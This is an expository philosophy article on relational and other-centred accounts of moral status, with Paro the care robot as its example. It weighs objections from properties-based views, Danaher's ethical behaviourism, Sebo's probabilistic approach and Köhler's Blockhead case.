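# Objections to relational and other-centred ethics for technology, and the replies to them

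## What do relational and other-centred approaches claim?

Relational approaches to moral status hold that a being counts morally because of its relations to others, and that its own features, such as consciousness or the ability to feel pain, do not settle whether it counts. Their best-known defenders in the ethics of technology are Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, and David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University. Both have written about robots, artificial intelligence, animals and the natural environment.

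*The Moral Standing of Machines* (Coeckelbergh, 2013) describes how elderly people who use Paro, a care robot that looks like a baby seal, stroke it, cuddle it and talk to it much as they would with a baby or a pet. People who play with Pleo, a robotic dinosaur, take care that it does not fall. Both groups usually know very well that the robot is a machine. Suppose that a carer in a nursing home asks a woman to switch off her Paro for the night, and she hesitates because it seems unkind. Is Paro something she can be unkind to?

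Philosophers would call this a question about the robot's moral status, also called moral standing. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Someone who smashes a neighbour's bicycle wrongs the neighbour, not the bicycle. A being with moral status is a moral patient, whether or not it can itself act rightly or wrongly. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient, though nobody holds it responsible for anything. If Paro is not a moral patient, the woman may still have reasons to handle it gently, since it belongs to the home and rough treatment might upset the other residents. But those reasons are about people, and her hesitation seemed to be about the seal.

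Coeckelbergh finds it unhelpful to say that she is anthropomorphising, which means attributing human qualities to a thing that may lack them. This would be an easy mistake to make with Paro, a social robot built to interact with people in ways that resemble dealing with a person or an animal. But in his view, this explanation makes every response except the "correct" one look childish or ignorant, and it does not explain why sensible people think one thing about robots and do another.

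### The properties approach and its reversal

The ready answer relies on a pattern of reasoning that Coeckelbergh calls the properties approach: a being has moral status because of features it has in itself. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set the pattern out in three steps, which they take from Coeckelbergh's book of 2012:

1. Any being with property P thereby has moral status S.
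2. E is a being with P.
3. So E has S.

If P is the capacity to suffer and E is a pig, it follows that the pig has moral status. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, argues this way. Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, used the same form of argument but chose a different property for P, being the "subject of a life" (roughly, having a life that can go well or badly for the one who lives it).

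The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. Coeckelbergh questions the premises. He asks how anyone can know that this property, and no other, confers status, and how anyone can tell whether a given entity has it, since the favoured properties are mostly inner states that no observer can see.

The schema gives only a *sufficient* condition for moral status, so a defender of properties who accepts its three steps can use it to argue that a being has moral status, but not that a robot lacks it. If the capacity to suffer is enough for moral status and Paro cannot suffer, it does not follow that Paro has no moral status, because some other feature might also be enough. Excluding Paro requires the stronger premise that a certain property, or at least one from a certain list, is *necessary* for moral status. Coeckelbergh is objecting to this stronger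 premise when he complains of the philosopher who "knows" that an entity is not conscious and concludes that it cannot have moral standing.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think this procedure reverses the actual order. On their account, people first meet another being in some relation to themselves, and in that meeting they already treat it as someone or as something. They "find" the properties that appear to justify that treatment only later. The woman in the nursing home stroked Paro and grew fond of it without first establishing that it has feelings. If a visitor pressed her, she might say that it likes being stroked.

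They also describe the reversal in terms that go back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who asked how a statement about what *ought* to be could follow from statements about what *is*. Standard ethical theories, they write, derive the ought from a prior is, so a being's nature determines how others should treat it. The relational approach starts with an obligation to respond to the other and derives the description of what the other is from that response.

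The order in which people come by their beliefs does not on its own discredit the properties approach. The schema is an inference, and its premises support its conclusion whatever order a person arrives at them in. The reversed version, told as a story about the woman and her seal, describes a sequence of events. If a detective suspects the butler on a hunch and finds his fingerprints a week later, the fingerprints are still evidence. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also make a much stronger claim, that people *project* the properties onto beings they have already decided to treat as significant, as if the detective had planted the fingerprints. If that is true in general, it seriously undermines the schema, but the woman's story does not establish it.

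### How the view developed

Coeckelbergh's first version of the view, from 2010, left a place for properties. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh recall that moral consideration depended on how far a robot had become part of social reality and what responsibilities people had towards it. Properties mattered as "properties-as-they-appear-to-us" within a social context. On this view, Paro's seeming pleasure at being stroked could count as a feature of the seal as the woman experiences it, without anyone first examining how the robot works inside.

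In *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), Coeckelbergh broadened his question from which beings have moral status, and on what basis, to what makes it possible for people to ascribe moral status at all. To ascribe moral status to something is to treat or describe it as having that status, whether or not it does. The conditions he lists are linguistic, social and cultural, bodily, technological, religious, historical and spatial. In the nursing home, the conditions already in place before the woman first picked Paro up could include the choice between "it" and "he", the routines of the ward, and the designers' decision to make the machine look like a baby animal.

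Gunkel's review of the book, *Mark Coeckelbergh* (2013), describes the position as *relational*, because moral status comes about between beings rather than within one of them; *phenomenological*, because it concerns how things appear in experience, not what may lie behind the appearance; and *transcendental* in Kant's sense, because it is an inquiry into what makes something possible.

The last two words are meant to prevent a misreading that Coeckelbergh anticipated, in which a relation simply replaces the property: relation R is sufficient for moral status, E stands in R, so E has moral status. This argument would have the same form as the property-based one, and the old doubts would return, now about which relations count and how anyone knows that they hold. Coeckelbergh therefore warned readers not to take the book as an alternative moral ontology, that is, a better description of what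 moral status really is.

Coeckelbergh goes further in this direction in his 2013 article, giving less weight to relations among entities "out there" and more to the relation between the person who ascribes status and the thing that receives it. A robot can appear as a machine, a pet or a companion, and none of these has automatic priority. He adds that some ways of seeing may be better than others, but people have to judge this in particular situations and cannot derive it from a theory of properties. Moral standing, if we need to speak of it at all, grows within a relation. When an elderly person is attached to her Paro and regards it as a pet or a baby, he says, we need to discuss her relation with the robot rather than the robot's "moral standing".

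*David J. Gunkel* (2012), Coeckelbergh's review of Gunkel's book *The Machine Question* (2012), places the book in a growing debate about whether machines can be moral agents, or at least moral patients. Gunkel came to the subject differently, starting from other-centred ethics, which begins with the claim that another makes on me before I know what that other is. Its main source is Emmanuel Levinas, a twentieth-century French philosopher who held that ethics comes before ontology. On his view, another person confronts me and makes me responsible (Levinas called this "the face"), and I do not first have to work out what kind of thing is in front of me. Gunkel agrees that responsibility comes before this knowledge, but he rejects Levinas's restriction to human beings, which he regards as a fault.

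The two lines of thought met in 2013. Gunkel's only stated criticism of Coeckelbergh's book was that it left out Levinas. Coeckelbergh responded by drawing on Levinas in an article that year, but departed from him in two ways. Like Gunkel, he wanted to leave room for encounters with animals and robots. He also thought that the meeting of an "I" and a "you" was too narrow a frame, since language, society and technology have shaped both parties before they meet. In *Facing Animals*, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2014) used the combined approach to criticise Singer and Regan. They argued that Singer's and Regan's shared assumptions marginalise and exclude others, despite efforts to the contrary.

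They still differ on whether moral status can be decided. Gunkel speaks of *deciding* who belongs in the moral "we". Coeckelbergh replied in 2013 that nobody can decide or declare this, and that people can at most influence how the boundary forms. By 2023 he was himself describing declarations as part of what creates moral status, so their views are now closer. If moral status is a matter of decision, a parliament or a company might settle the standing of robots by a vote or a policy, but if it has to develop, a vote might change very little.

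In *Robot Rights* (2018), Gunkel sorted the existing debate by two questions, whether robots *can* have rights and whether they *should*. Times Higher Education's *Robot Rights, by David J. Gunkel* lists the four resulting positions: robots cannot have rights and so should not; they can and so should; they can but should not; they cannot but should anyway. Gunkel found that none of the four resolves the matter, and he turned to Levinas to put the "should" before the "can". His reason, quoted in an LSE review of the book, is that any other entity is "first and foremost experienced in relationship to us". In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), he criticises something broader, the division of everything into persons and things on which Western law and moral philosophy have relied. The three-step schema sorts beings into those two categories, which Gunkel had come to think were part of the problem.

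### Three claims that often run together

The relational approach in Coeckelbergh's and Gunkel's writings includes at least three theses that need different kinds of support, although both its supporters and its critics tend to discuss it as a single thesis.

One claim, about *ascription*, is that people come to treat a being as mattering morally through encounters, habits, language and social roles, and seldom by checking for properties. This is a claim about psychology and history, so evidence from those fields can support it or count against it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh themselves ask for more empirical work on how people construct moral status.

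Another claim, about moral *status*, is that a being matters morally because of its relations, and that there is no prior fact inside the being for people to get right or wrong. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh express a similar view when they call the moral status of an AI system "a socially constructed recognition" that emerges from the relationships in which the system operates.

Relational and other-centred approaches also claim that people should be slow to classify other beings, be willing to let those beings make demands on them, and take responsibility for how they respond. Coeckelbergh even says that defining an animal's standing apart from its relations is already a moral violation. *Why Care About Robots?* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) is milder, calling for less certainty and more caution and patience in robot ethics.

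The claim about how people ascribe moral status does not entail the claim about what gives something that status. People learned which mushrooms are poisonous from deaths and word of mouth, and hardly ever from chemistry, but how they learned this does not explain what makes the mushrooms poisonous. A banknote, by contrast, is money more or less because people came to accept it as money. The relational account of ascription therefore supports the relational account of status only if moral status is more like money than like poison. Defenders of the properties approach think it is more like poison, in that the pig's pain existed and mattered before anyone noticed it. Much of the dispute is about which comparison is right, and evidence about how people behave with robots cannot settle that.

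The claim about response also doesn't depend on the claim about status. Someone could believe that sentience alone gives a being moral status, and still conclude that people should be careful and slow to dismiss other beings because it is hard to tell which ones are sentient. Jeff Sebo comes close to this view. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh cite his book *The Moral Circle* as an example of the properties approach, and describe him as willing to extend moral status to AI on a high probability of sentience. Conversely, someone might accept that robots acquire moral status by taking up roles in human life, and infer that people should not give them those roles.

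The claims are separate, so an objection can succeed against one without refuting the others. Suppose psychologists showed that people first judge whether a thing can feel and only then begin to treat it kindly. That would damage the claim about ascription but not the claim about status, since relations might still confer status even if people believe otherwise. Now suppose a stranger comes across a stray dog that no human being has ever met. If the stranger could wrong the dog by hurting it, even in the first moment of the encounter, that seems to be a problem for the claim about status. It isn't a problem for the claim about ascription, because nobody has ascribed anything to a dog that nobody has met. The carer in the nursing home may fairly complain that she can't tell from "respond responsibly" whether to press the switch. This is an objection to the claim about response, and she could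 make it while accepting everything else.

Replies can make the same mistake. A relational ethicist who answers the case of the dog by explaining how communities have drawn their moral boundaries has switched from discussing moral status to discussing how people ascribe it.

It is unclear how firmly Coeckelbergh holds the claim about status. He warned readers off a new moral ontology, and he ends his 2013 article by saying that it makes no direct argument about the moral standing of anything. If we take him at his word, objections about what moral status consists in do not apply to him, but he also has no answer to the woman's question of whether Paro can be wronged. Yet he also writes that moral standing grows within the moral relation and "is not prior to it", which does sound like a view about status. Perhaps he thinks it makes no sense to ask what status a being has apart from anyone's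 ascribing it. But that is also a claim about status, though a negative one, and it needs defending. Gunkel's commitment to the claim is clearer. According to the 2025 chapter, his books show that roles in human society can and should determine the moral and legal standing of robots and AI.

### What draws people to the approach

Part of the relational approach's appeal is that it can include many kinds of beings. On the usual view, mountains, rivers and forests are not conscious or sentient, so an approach that bases moral status on those properties cannot include them directly. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that this is why environmental ethicists have had to think in relational terms from the beginning. The relational approach also draws attention to the practices that turn animals into things. On the relational view, we can criticise industrial farming for defining a pig as raw material,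 whatever we conclude about the pig's mind. The approach also lets its defenders learn from traditions outside modern Western philosophy, such as Ubuntu thought in Africa and indigenous ideas of kinship.

Another motive, probably the stronger one, is suspicion of criteria. People in power have used rationality and similar properties to rank human beings and to justify abusing those they ranked lower. If such tests have so often served the people who set them, there is reason to distrust the next one, including one that admits dogs and shuts out machines. But Coeckelbergh himself grants that people in Western culture also argued from properties when they emancipated slaves and women and, in part, some animals. Reformers made their case by showing that the excluded could speak, reason or suffer. The record therefore counts against bad criteria and against the confidence of those who apply them,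 but it is a much weaker case against having any criteria. Relations have excluded people too, since a stranger or an outcast is someone who stands in the wrong relation to the group.

Someone can take an interest in the relational approach, and ask whether a robot could have moral status, without believing that robots have rights. In *The Other Question*, Gunkel (2019) starts from the controversy over a European Parliament proposal, which had suggested that robots and AI might need to count as "electronic persons". He asks when, "if ever", such systems would have a claim to moral and legal standing, and he objects to people who rule the question out in advance. A view on which social roles determine standing can also imply that a robot has none, if its role in people's lives amounts to that of a toaster.

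Coeckelbergh is more doubtful still. He wrote in 2013 that it remained to be seen whether relations with robots could ever make possible the kind of ethical relation he had in mind, and that he doubted it. He thought there might be room for moral experiences somewhere between a "mere machine" and an "other" in Levinas's sense. He also said there were more urgent concerns than robots, and gave animals as an example.

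## Does doubt about other minds justify setting properties aside?

If the carer in the nursing home says that Paro feels nothing, a relational ethicist can ask how she knows. Much of the case for the relational approach starts from this question. In numbered steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers disagree about which property gives a being moral status, and they have no agreed way of settling it.
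2. The usual candidates, such as consciousness and sentience, are inner states that nobody can observe in another being.
3. So nobody who relies on properties can know which beings have moral status.
4. People have to treat animals and machines in some way now, and cannot wait for knowledge that may never come.
5. So moral status does not depend on properties. It depends on relations, which people can observe.

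All the premises appear in Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's work, though they do not number them. They ask "why, exactly, does a particular AI lack sentience?", and they describe social relationships as objectively observable, unlike what goes on inside a being.

The main problem is in the move to the last step. Suppose a patient under anaesthetic cannot move or speak, and no monitor shows whether she is aware of the surgery. The anaesthetist has to act now, and it would be sensible to increase the dose. But whether she is in pain does not depend on how anyone in the room relates to her, and if she is, it matters even if nobody ever finds out. Uncertainty can change what the anaesthetist ought to do without changing whether she is in pain.

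A relational ethicist could object that the example assumes what is in dispute. Pain may be a fact about the patient, but the two sides disagree about whether moral status is that kind of fact. This objection is fair, though it also shows how little the argument from doubt contributes. If moral status depends on what people accept, as money does, it would do so even if we could read every mind perfectly. Doubt will not change what moral status depends on if it is like poison instead. We have to decide which comparison is right on other grounds.

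The disagreement in step 1 is not a reason to favour relations either, because people also disagree about which relations matter and whether being someone's pet should count for more than being someone's livestock.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have a stronger reply, which they put in Kant's terms. They write that people can never access what a thing is in itself, only how it appears to them. If so, it seems pointless to make moral status depend on what a being is in itself, since nobody could apply the standard.

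Other people are also inaccessible "in themselves", yet nobody concludes from this that a burn might not hurt the man in the next room. If Kant's limit still allows us to know, in the ordinary way, that the man can feel, then it also allows us to find out something about Paro. If it rules out even that ordinary knowledge, it is a general scepticism that hardly anyone could live by, and it gives no reason to treat robots differently.

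It is also hard to doubt consistently. In *Do zombie robots have rights?*, Coeckelbergh wrote that current robots do not meet the hard criteria of consciousness and sentience, and that in the foreseeable future there would be at most "robot zombies" that imitate such features. He then objected to existing theories on the grounds that nobody can know for sure what properties an entity has. If so, he cannot know that the robots are zombies. Perhaps he only meant that robots fail by the standards most people use, but he sounds about as confident as the carer.

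### Uncertainty as a practical problem

Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI, accepts in *Is It Time for Robot Rights?* (2021) that it is hard to know the moral status of others. He treats this as a reason to look for better theories, based on how beings behave and how they work inside. In his view, we are uncertain because our knowledge is limited, and this does not entitle us to decide who has moral status.

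Kęstutis Mosakas defended what he calls the standard properties-based view in a 2021 chapter, *Machine Moral Standing*, and developed it at greater length in *Rights for Intelligent Robots?* (2024). In the book, he argues that phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being, is necessary for moral status. He also argues that sentience and sapience (roughly, higher intelligence of the kind that includes self-awareness) are each sufficient. His account adds a necessary condition that could exclude a robot, which the three-step schema lacked.

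He agrees with Gunkel that we have trouble detecting consciousness, but calls this an "inherent practical limitation" of an otherwise very plausible account. A jury in a murder trial has a similar limitation, because it did not see the killing and may never be sure who did it. Nobody proposes that guilt should therefore consist in the defendant's relations with the jury. We want the jury to have good evidence.

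Mosakas follows the philosopher Nicholas Agar in holding that people can be justified in believing to varying degrees that a being has mental states, and that they should consider both its outward behaviour and its internal structure. This weakens step 3 of the argument, because a belief can be justified without being certain. The carer can be almost certain that the man in the next room has mental states, fairly sure that a mouse does, and strongly inclined to doubt that Paro feels anything, though she has observed none of their inner states.

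A defender of the relational approach might answer that these degrees of belief only reflect how familiar a being seems to us. This is partly right, since people are readier to believe that a seal pup has a mind than that an octopus does, before anyone studies either. But correcting this bias requires evidence about the octopus, and anyone who says that people have underestimated its mind assumes that there is something to estimate.

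### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

John Danaher, an Irish philosopher and legal scholar, takes the doubt more seriously than Mosakas does, and draws a different conclusion from it. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, defends ethical behaviourism, the view that a robot which behaves roughly like a being with moral status should receive the same status. His argument has two premises:

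1. If a robot is roughly equivalent in its behaviour to a being that, by wide agreement, has significant moral status, then it is right to give the robot that same status.
2. Robots can be roughly equivalent in their behaviour to such beings.

It can therefore be right to give robots significant moral status. "Roughly equivalent" means that the robot consistently shows most of the relevant behaviour in similar circumstances, even if it doesn't fidget or sweat.

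Danaher supports premise 1 by appealing to the limits of what we can know. He does not deny that inner states exist, and he allows readers to believe that sentience ultimately gives humans and animals their moral status. But he thinks we can detect sentience only through behaviour. If a dog's yelping and recoiling justify our belief that it feels pain, then to be consistent we should accept the same behaviour as sufficient evidence in a robot. Anyone who refuses must also stop relying on that behaviour in the dog's case, and will then need some other observable pattern, which a robot might also show.

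Danaher applies this to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that looks and acts exactly like a human but has no experiences. He says we should treat it like any other human because we would have no way of telling that it was a zombie. Suppose instead that your spouse of twenty years turns out to be an alien from the Andromeda galaxy with a silicon-based biology. If your spouse is as loving as ever, Danaher thinks it would be remarkably cruel to withdraw their moral status.

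People can still fake things such as pain. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg and you see him jumping up and down the next day, you have good reason to think he lied. But you learned this from more of his behaviour, not by directly observing whether he was in pain.

As for premise 2, how soon robots could qualify depends on what they are compared with. Matching a competent adult human would be very difficult, though Danaher does not think it impossible. Matching a chicken or a mouse would be much easier, and he suspects robots may be close to it. He takes this lower threshold seriously because many philosophers consider it worse to exclude a deserving being than to include an undeserving one.

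Danaher says that his view is consistent with the relational approach, since on both views we should attend to how a being presents itself and not to its metaphysics. They differ on how much relations matter. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel had suggested that giving an animal a name, or having it live in the house, helps to bring it into the moral circle. Danaher imagines a robot that behaves just like a human but has no name and no dealings with people. He finds it hard to see why these differences should matter, and says that the robot's behaviour would trump them. On his view, a being can have a moral claim without such relations, though they may add to it. His view also gives the carer a way to know what to look for, and he notes that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel do not intend theirs to give clear guidance.

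So Danaher's view is closer to the properties approach than it looks. He calls the two similar, but notes that he accepts behaviour as evidence of the property.

### Evidence for status is not status

The obvious objection to Danaher is that behaviour is at best evidence that a being has moral status. Smoke is good evidence of fire, but not once we know it comes from a smoke machine. Danaher can reply that we can look for the fire directly, but nobody can do that with another being's pain. He agrees that evidence and status are different, since his argument is only about what we are justified in believing. But he also writes that performance can be enough to ground a claim of moral status, which makes the two easy to confuse.

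The more damaging objection is that we have evidence of minds besides behaviour. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, starts from how people infer minds. When a mother gives her child fruit and says she wants the child to grow up healthy, the best explanation is that she has a mind, loves the child and believes that fruit is good for the child. When a dog screams, shrinks away, and afterwards avoids the man who hit it, the best explanation is that it felt pain. These are inferences to the best explanation, so they are strong only when the alternative explanations are weak.

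A robot dog might do all the same things. It may scream because it feels pain, or because its designers built it to scream when hit. Smids thinks the second explanation is clearly better. Nobody currently knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and even if someone did, the feeling would complicate the design without improving the robot's performance. The robot also lacks the nerves and brain known to be involved in a dog's pain, and it shares no evolutionary ancestry with us.

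Smids treats a robot's material as evidence about whether it could be conscious, but doesn't claim that consciousness requires biological material. He discusses Kevin Warwick's robots, which are controlled by a network of neurons grown from a rat foetus. We know that biological brains can support consciousness and don't yet know whether silicon can, so the rat neurons are a reason to take more seriously the possibility that these robots are conscious.

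Danaher could partly defend his view by admitting the missing nerves as evidence, since he counts every observable pattern as behaviour, including the workings of the brain. But then the robot dog would no longer be roughly equivalent to a dog, and ethical behaviourism would become very like Mosakas's view that behaviour and structure both count. Danaher adds that behaviour should still have priority because neuroscientists work out which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in scanners what they are feeling. This does not follow, since people first learned to trust thermometers by checking them against what felt hot and cold, and now rightly trust the thermometer over their own hands.

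Smids also asks how Danaher can tell which behaviour is relevant. Danaher says that sweating is not needed for moral status and that cognitive behaviour may be what matters. Smids replies that the only reason to pick out cognitive behaviour is a prior view that cognitive capacities matter, so ethical behaviourism can't stay neutral about properties as Danaher wants. Köhler makes a related argument in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, that views of this kind need a theory of mind, and it applies to the relational approach too.

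Smids's argument is weaker when a machine learns its behaviour from data. "The designers built it to scream" is a good explanation if they wrote that instruction themselves. But if the machine learned to scream, perhaps nobody intended that response, and Danaher points out that such machines may not serve any clearly interpretable end. We can therefore infer less from the makers' intentions. We could still say that the machine learned to imitate beings in pain, but to rule out other explanations we would need to know more about what the learning had produced inside it.

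### Could a test remove the doubt?

If scientists had a reliable test for consciousness, step 2 would be much weaker. Steve Torrance (2014), who contrasts "social-relationism" with realism about moral status, expects the details of the relevant features to be a matter for objective scientific inquiry.

Nobody has such a test yet. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of recent books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, concedes that we don't know what consciousness is, what it does, which entities have it or how to test for it. It calls the theories "intimidatingly various" and the methods dubious.

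It is harder to test a machine for consciousness than a person. One could ask it to do or say things that conscious beings do or say, but a system that has learned from human writing how people describe pain may pass without feeling any. One could also look inside the machine for the features that a theory of consciousness requires. The result would be only as reliable as the theory, and a rival theory might give the opposite result for the same machine. Mosakas discusses the limits of such theory-specific approaches and considers probabilistic reasoning more promising.

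Some of the doubt is probably permanent. No test will let us feel what another being feels, and a determined sceptic could reject any result. But this is equally true of other humans, and we still give them painkillers. The rest of the doubt comes from not knowing what kinds of physical system can be conscious, and a better theory could reduce it. Such a theory may never arrive, but an argument for giving up on properties would need the stronger claim that it can't, and the present disagreement doesn't show that.

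The doubt is also much greater for some beings than for others. If engineers can trace a machine's every movement from a sensor through a few simple rules to a motor, they can explain its behaviour well without referring to pain. They may have no comparable explanation for a large learned system. Saying "nobody can know" about both machines ignores this difference.

### Acting on a probability

Even if the doubt never goes away, people can still base moral consideration on properties and act on the chance that a being has them. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, takes this approach in *The Moral Circle* (2025). In *Does AI Deserve Our Protection?*, he summarises the book's advice as humility and caution towards any entity that might have sentience, agency or another morally significant feature.

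In an article on AI, Sebo and Long base the argument on two premises: humans have a duty to extend moral consideration to any being that, given the evidence, has a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. They conclude that humans have a duty to extend moral consideration to some AI systems by then.

Much depends on what counts as a "non-negligible" chance, and according to a review from WellBeing International, Sebo puts the threshold at roughly one in a thousand. He asks readers to imagine sharing an apartment with two roommates who look and behave like ordinary humans, and then learning that one is a Neanderthal and the other a robot with a brain of silicon chips. Most people would then feel less sure that the robot could feel anything, but Sebo would let them disregard it only if they were more than 99.9 per cent sure that it felt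 nothing.

If we weight possible suffering by its probability, a robot can count for something, but for far less than a dog. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company plans an endurance test on a robot. The test will cause 100 units of suffering if the robot can suffer, and the company's best estimate of the chance that it can is 1 in 500. The expected suffering is 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2 units. The staff should use a gentler test if the tedium it causes them is equivalent to 0.05 units of suffering, but they need not if it is equivalent to 5 units. If the test were on a dog with a 95 per cent chance of being able to suffer, the expected suffering would be 95 units, so they should use the gentler test even if their tedium were equivalent to 5 units.

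This is only one way to use a probability, and it has an awkward consequence. If the company tests a million such robots, the expected suffering rises to 200,000 units, equal to the certain suffering of 2,000 dogs. Yet robots of the same model are probably all sentient or all not, so there is a 998 in 1,000 chance that a very expensive precaution would benefit nobody. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* finds that the principles in all three of the books under review look radical when taken at face value, and that their authors play this down by recommending fairly conservative near-term steps. In *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, Sebo (2024) compares his framework with Birch's and describes both as precautionary, concluding that many invertebrates and future AI systems merit moral consideration or at least further investigation.

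Gunkel and Coeckelbergh object that Sebo's framework is still a properties approach. They greatly overstate his threshold when they refer to a "high probability" of sentience, but they classify his view correctly, because it holds that a being's consciousness matters whether or not anyone has formed a relationship with it. The probability is only a guide for people who don't know whether the being is conscious.

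This is much less clearly a fault. The argument from doubt was that the properties approach requires knowledge nobody has, and Sebo doesn't require it. Coeckelbergh's complaint about the philosopher who "knows" that a machine is not conscious doesn't apply either, since Sebo requires that philosopher to show that the chance of consciousness is negligible. Even the disagreement about *which* property matters can go into the estimate. Someone unsure whether sentience or agency is the right criterion can give some weight to each, and even to the possibility that the relational approach is correct.

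A relational ethicist could still object that the people who supply the probabilities may be biased. A company that sells robots might prefer a very low estimate, or a very high one if affection for the machines is good for business, and people who have always treated a creature as a thing will tend to guess low. This is a serious practical worry, but it is a reason to get the estimates from people with less at stake and to check them against evidence. Relying on relations instead would not avoid the problem, because the company could shape its customers' relations with robots at least as easily as it could shape an estimate.

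Rivers and forests are a better case for Gunkel and Coeckelbergh. Someone who believes that a river matters for its own sake has a reason to look beyond sentience. But that reason isn't doubt about other minds, since very few people are unsure whether a river can feel.

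## Do properties return through the relation?

The woman in the nursing home grew fond of Paro but not of her walking frame, though she probably spends more of the day with the frame. The obvious explanation lies in the robot's properties: it has fur and large eyes, and it moves when she strokes it. A relational ethicist who sets properties aside at the start may therefore have to bring them back to explain why a relation formed or why it matters.

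Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, calls the approach "a camouflaged variety of the properties-based approach", because how we relate to something depends on its properties. Someone who claims to judge beings only by how she relates to them, regardless of species, will often give moral status to the same beings as before, since she relates in the right way to those that have human properties. Robots can now join them because designers give robots the properties that encourage people to bond with them.

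Sætra's argument so far shows only that properties help to *cause* relations. Suppose a couple adopt a girl partly because she made them laugh when they first met. Their parental duties come from their relation to her, and they would owe her just as much if she became a solemn teenager. A relational ethicist could say that moral status works in the same way: properties help start the relation, and the relation grounds the status. The example doesn't prove this, since a stranger could also wrong the girl, but it shows that Sætra needs more than a causal claim.

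Sætra has another argument. Suppose the nursing home owns two Paros, one that the woman strokes every evening and one still in its box. If only actual relations count, she may have duties to her own Paro, but nobody has any to the one in the box. If potential relations are enough, the boxed one counts too. But its fur, eyes and sensors give it this potential while it is still in the box, so Sætra concludes that we are back with the properties approach. A relational ethicist might object that the potential also depends on human psychology. That is true, but the fur and sensors still distinguish the boxed Paro from a boxed kettle.

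### Which treatment is appropriate?

Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, makes the objection without relying on causes. In a passage of his *Humans and Robots* (2020) that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, he grants that Gunkel is "probably right" that we do not typically list someone's non-moral properties and then reason our way to the consideration we owe them. But he thinks properties, especially mental ones, still help to determine which treatment is appropriate.

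If I tread on a stranger's foot on a crowded bus, I apologise at once, without first considering whether the foot can feel pain. But I am apologising mainly for the pain. If the foot turns out to be a prosthesis, I have less to be sorry about, even though I would have reacted the same way. So a property I didn't consider still affects whether the apology was called for.

Nyholm therefore concedes the relational claim about ascription but still objects to the claim about status, so a reply to him has to do more than describe how people come to treat others as they do.

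### Safdari's enactive alternative

Abootaleb Safdari, himself a relationalist, calls Coeckelbergh's version of relationalism "superficial" because it risks returning to the approach Coeckelbergh set out to avoid. He makes this objection in *An Outline of Enactive Relationalism in the Philosophy of Robotics* (2025), which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote.

Someone could fit the apparent features of Coeckelbergh's 2010 version into the old three-step argument by changing a few words: any being that *appears* to have property P has moral status, Paro appears to have P, so Paro has moral status. An observer still checks the other being for a property, though now an apparent one.

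Safdari calls his alternative enactive relationalism. Enactivists think of a mind as something a living body does in dealing with its surroundings, not as a set of pictures inside the head. Those who study social life often speak of participatory sense-making, in which two parties create a meaning together that neither could have created alone. For example, two people meeting in a narrow corridor may both step to the same side, then both step to the other, and briefly keep blocking each other. Neither intended this pattern, and we could not find it by examining either person separately.

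The enactive approach appeals to relational ethicists because it treats the relation as something both parties do. Coeckelbergh's observer sees Paro, the robot seal, as a pet or a machine. An enactive relationalist can start with what happens between the woman and the seal, before anyone describes it as either.

But a person can do the corridor dance with a robot vacuum cleaner. If this is enough for a morally significant relation, people can have such relations with vacuum cleaners. To exclude them, an enactivist has to say what a real participant is, and many answer that it is a living body for which things can go well or badly. That is a property, and a fairly demanding one. Sætra faces the same choice when he separates relationalism into two kinds. If a relation requires the actual capacities for a mutual and reciprocated relationship, he thinks even the most sophisticated robots modelled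 on living things would fail to qualify. If perceived capacities are enough, people's tendency to see minds everywhere becomes a problem.

### Moral status on the model of colour

Sebastian Köhler, a philosopher at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management, gives the most detailed argument about perceived capacities. In *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, he asks whether we can settle the moral status of robots without first settling what has a mind. He uses "minimalism" for views on which we can.

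A minimalist must offer a sufficient condition for granting moral status that people can check without knowing whether a robot has a mind. The condition must also give believable verdicts about particular cases without relying on a theory of mind. Köhler argues that minimalists cannot meet both requirements. He examines ethical behaviourism and the relational approach because they are the least revisionary options, and leaves aside theories that would give moral status to a great many things that plainly seem to lack it.

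To make the relational approach definite enough to test, he reads it as a response-dependent account, like some accounts of colour. On those accounts, a tomato is red because it looks red to certain observers in certain conditions, such as people with normal sight in daylight. On the relational approach, read this way, a being has moral status because certain observers, in certain conditions, respond to it with moral regard, which includes feeling affection or respect for it and feeling uncomfortable when someone treats it in certain ways. These responses create the being's moral status, whereas we normally suppose that they are responses to a status it already has.

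Köhler admits that this may not be Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's official view, and notes that Coeckelbergh alludes to the comparison with colour without seeming to embrace it fully. The reading is generous, though, because it turns remarks about encounters into a claim about moral status that can be true or false. It also allows for mistakes, just as a white wall can look red under a red lamp.

### Blockhead and the Global Brain

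Köhler's first case comes from the philosopher Ned Block. At any moment, a woman can tell apart only finitely many inputs and respond in only finitely many ways. In principle, someone could therefore list what she would do in every situation her life could contain. Suppose engineers store this list on a chip and put the chip in a body that looks like hers. When you ask this "Blockhead twin" how it slept, the chip finds the entry for that question and the body produces the answer.

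Suppose a woman has a twin that behaves just as she would but only ever looks things up. If a boulder is about to crush them both and you can save only one, Köhler thinks you should obviously save the woman. He thinks the best explanation for this is that the twin has no mind.

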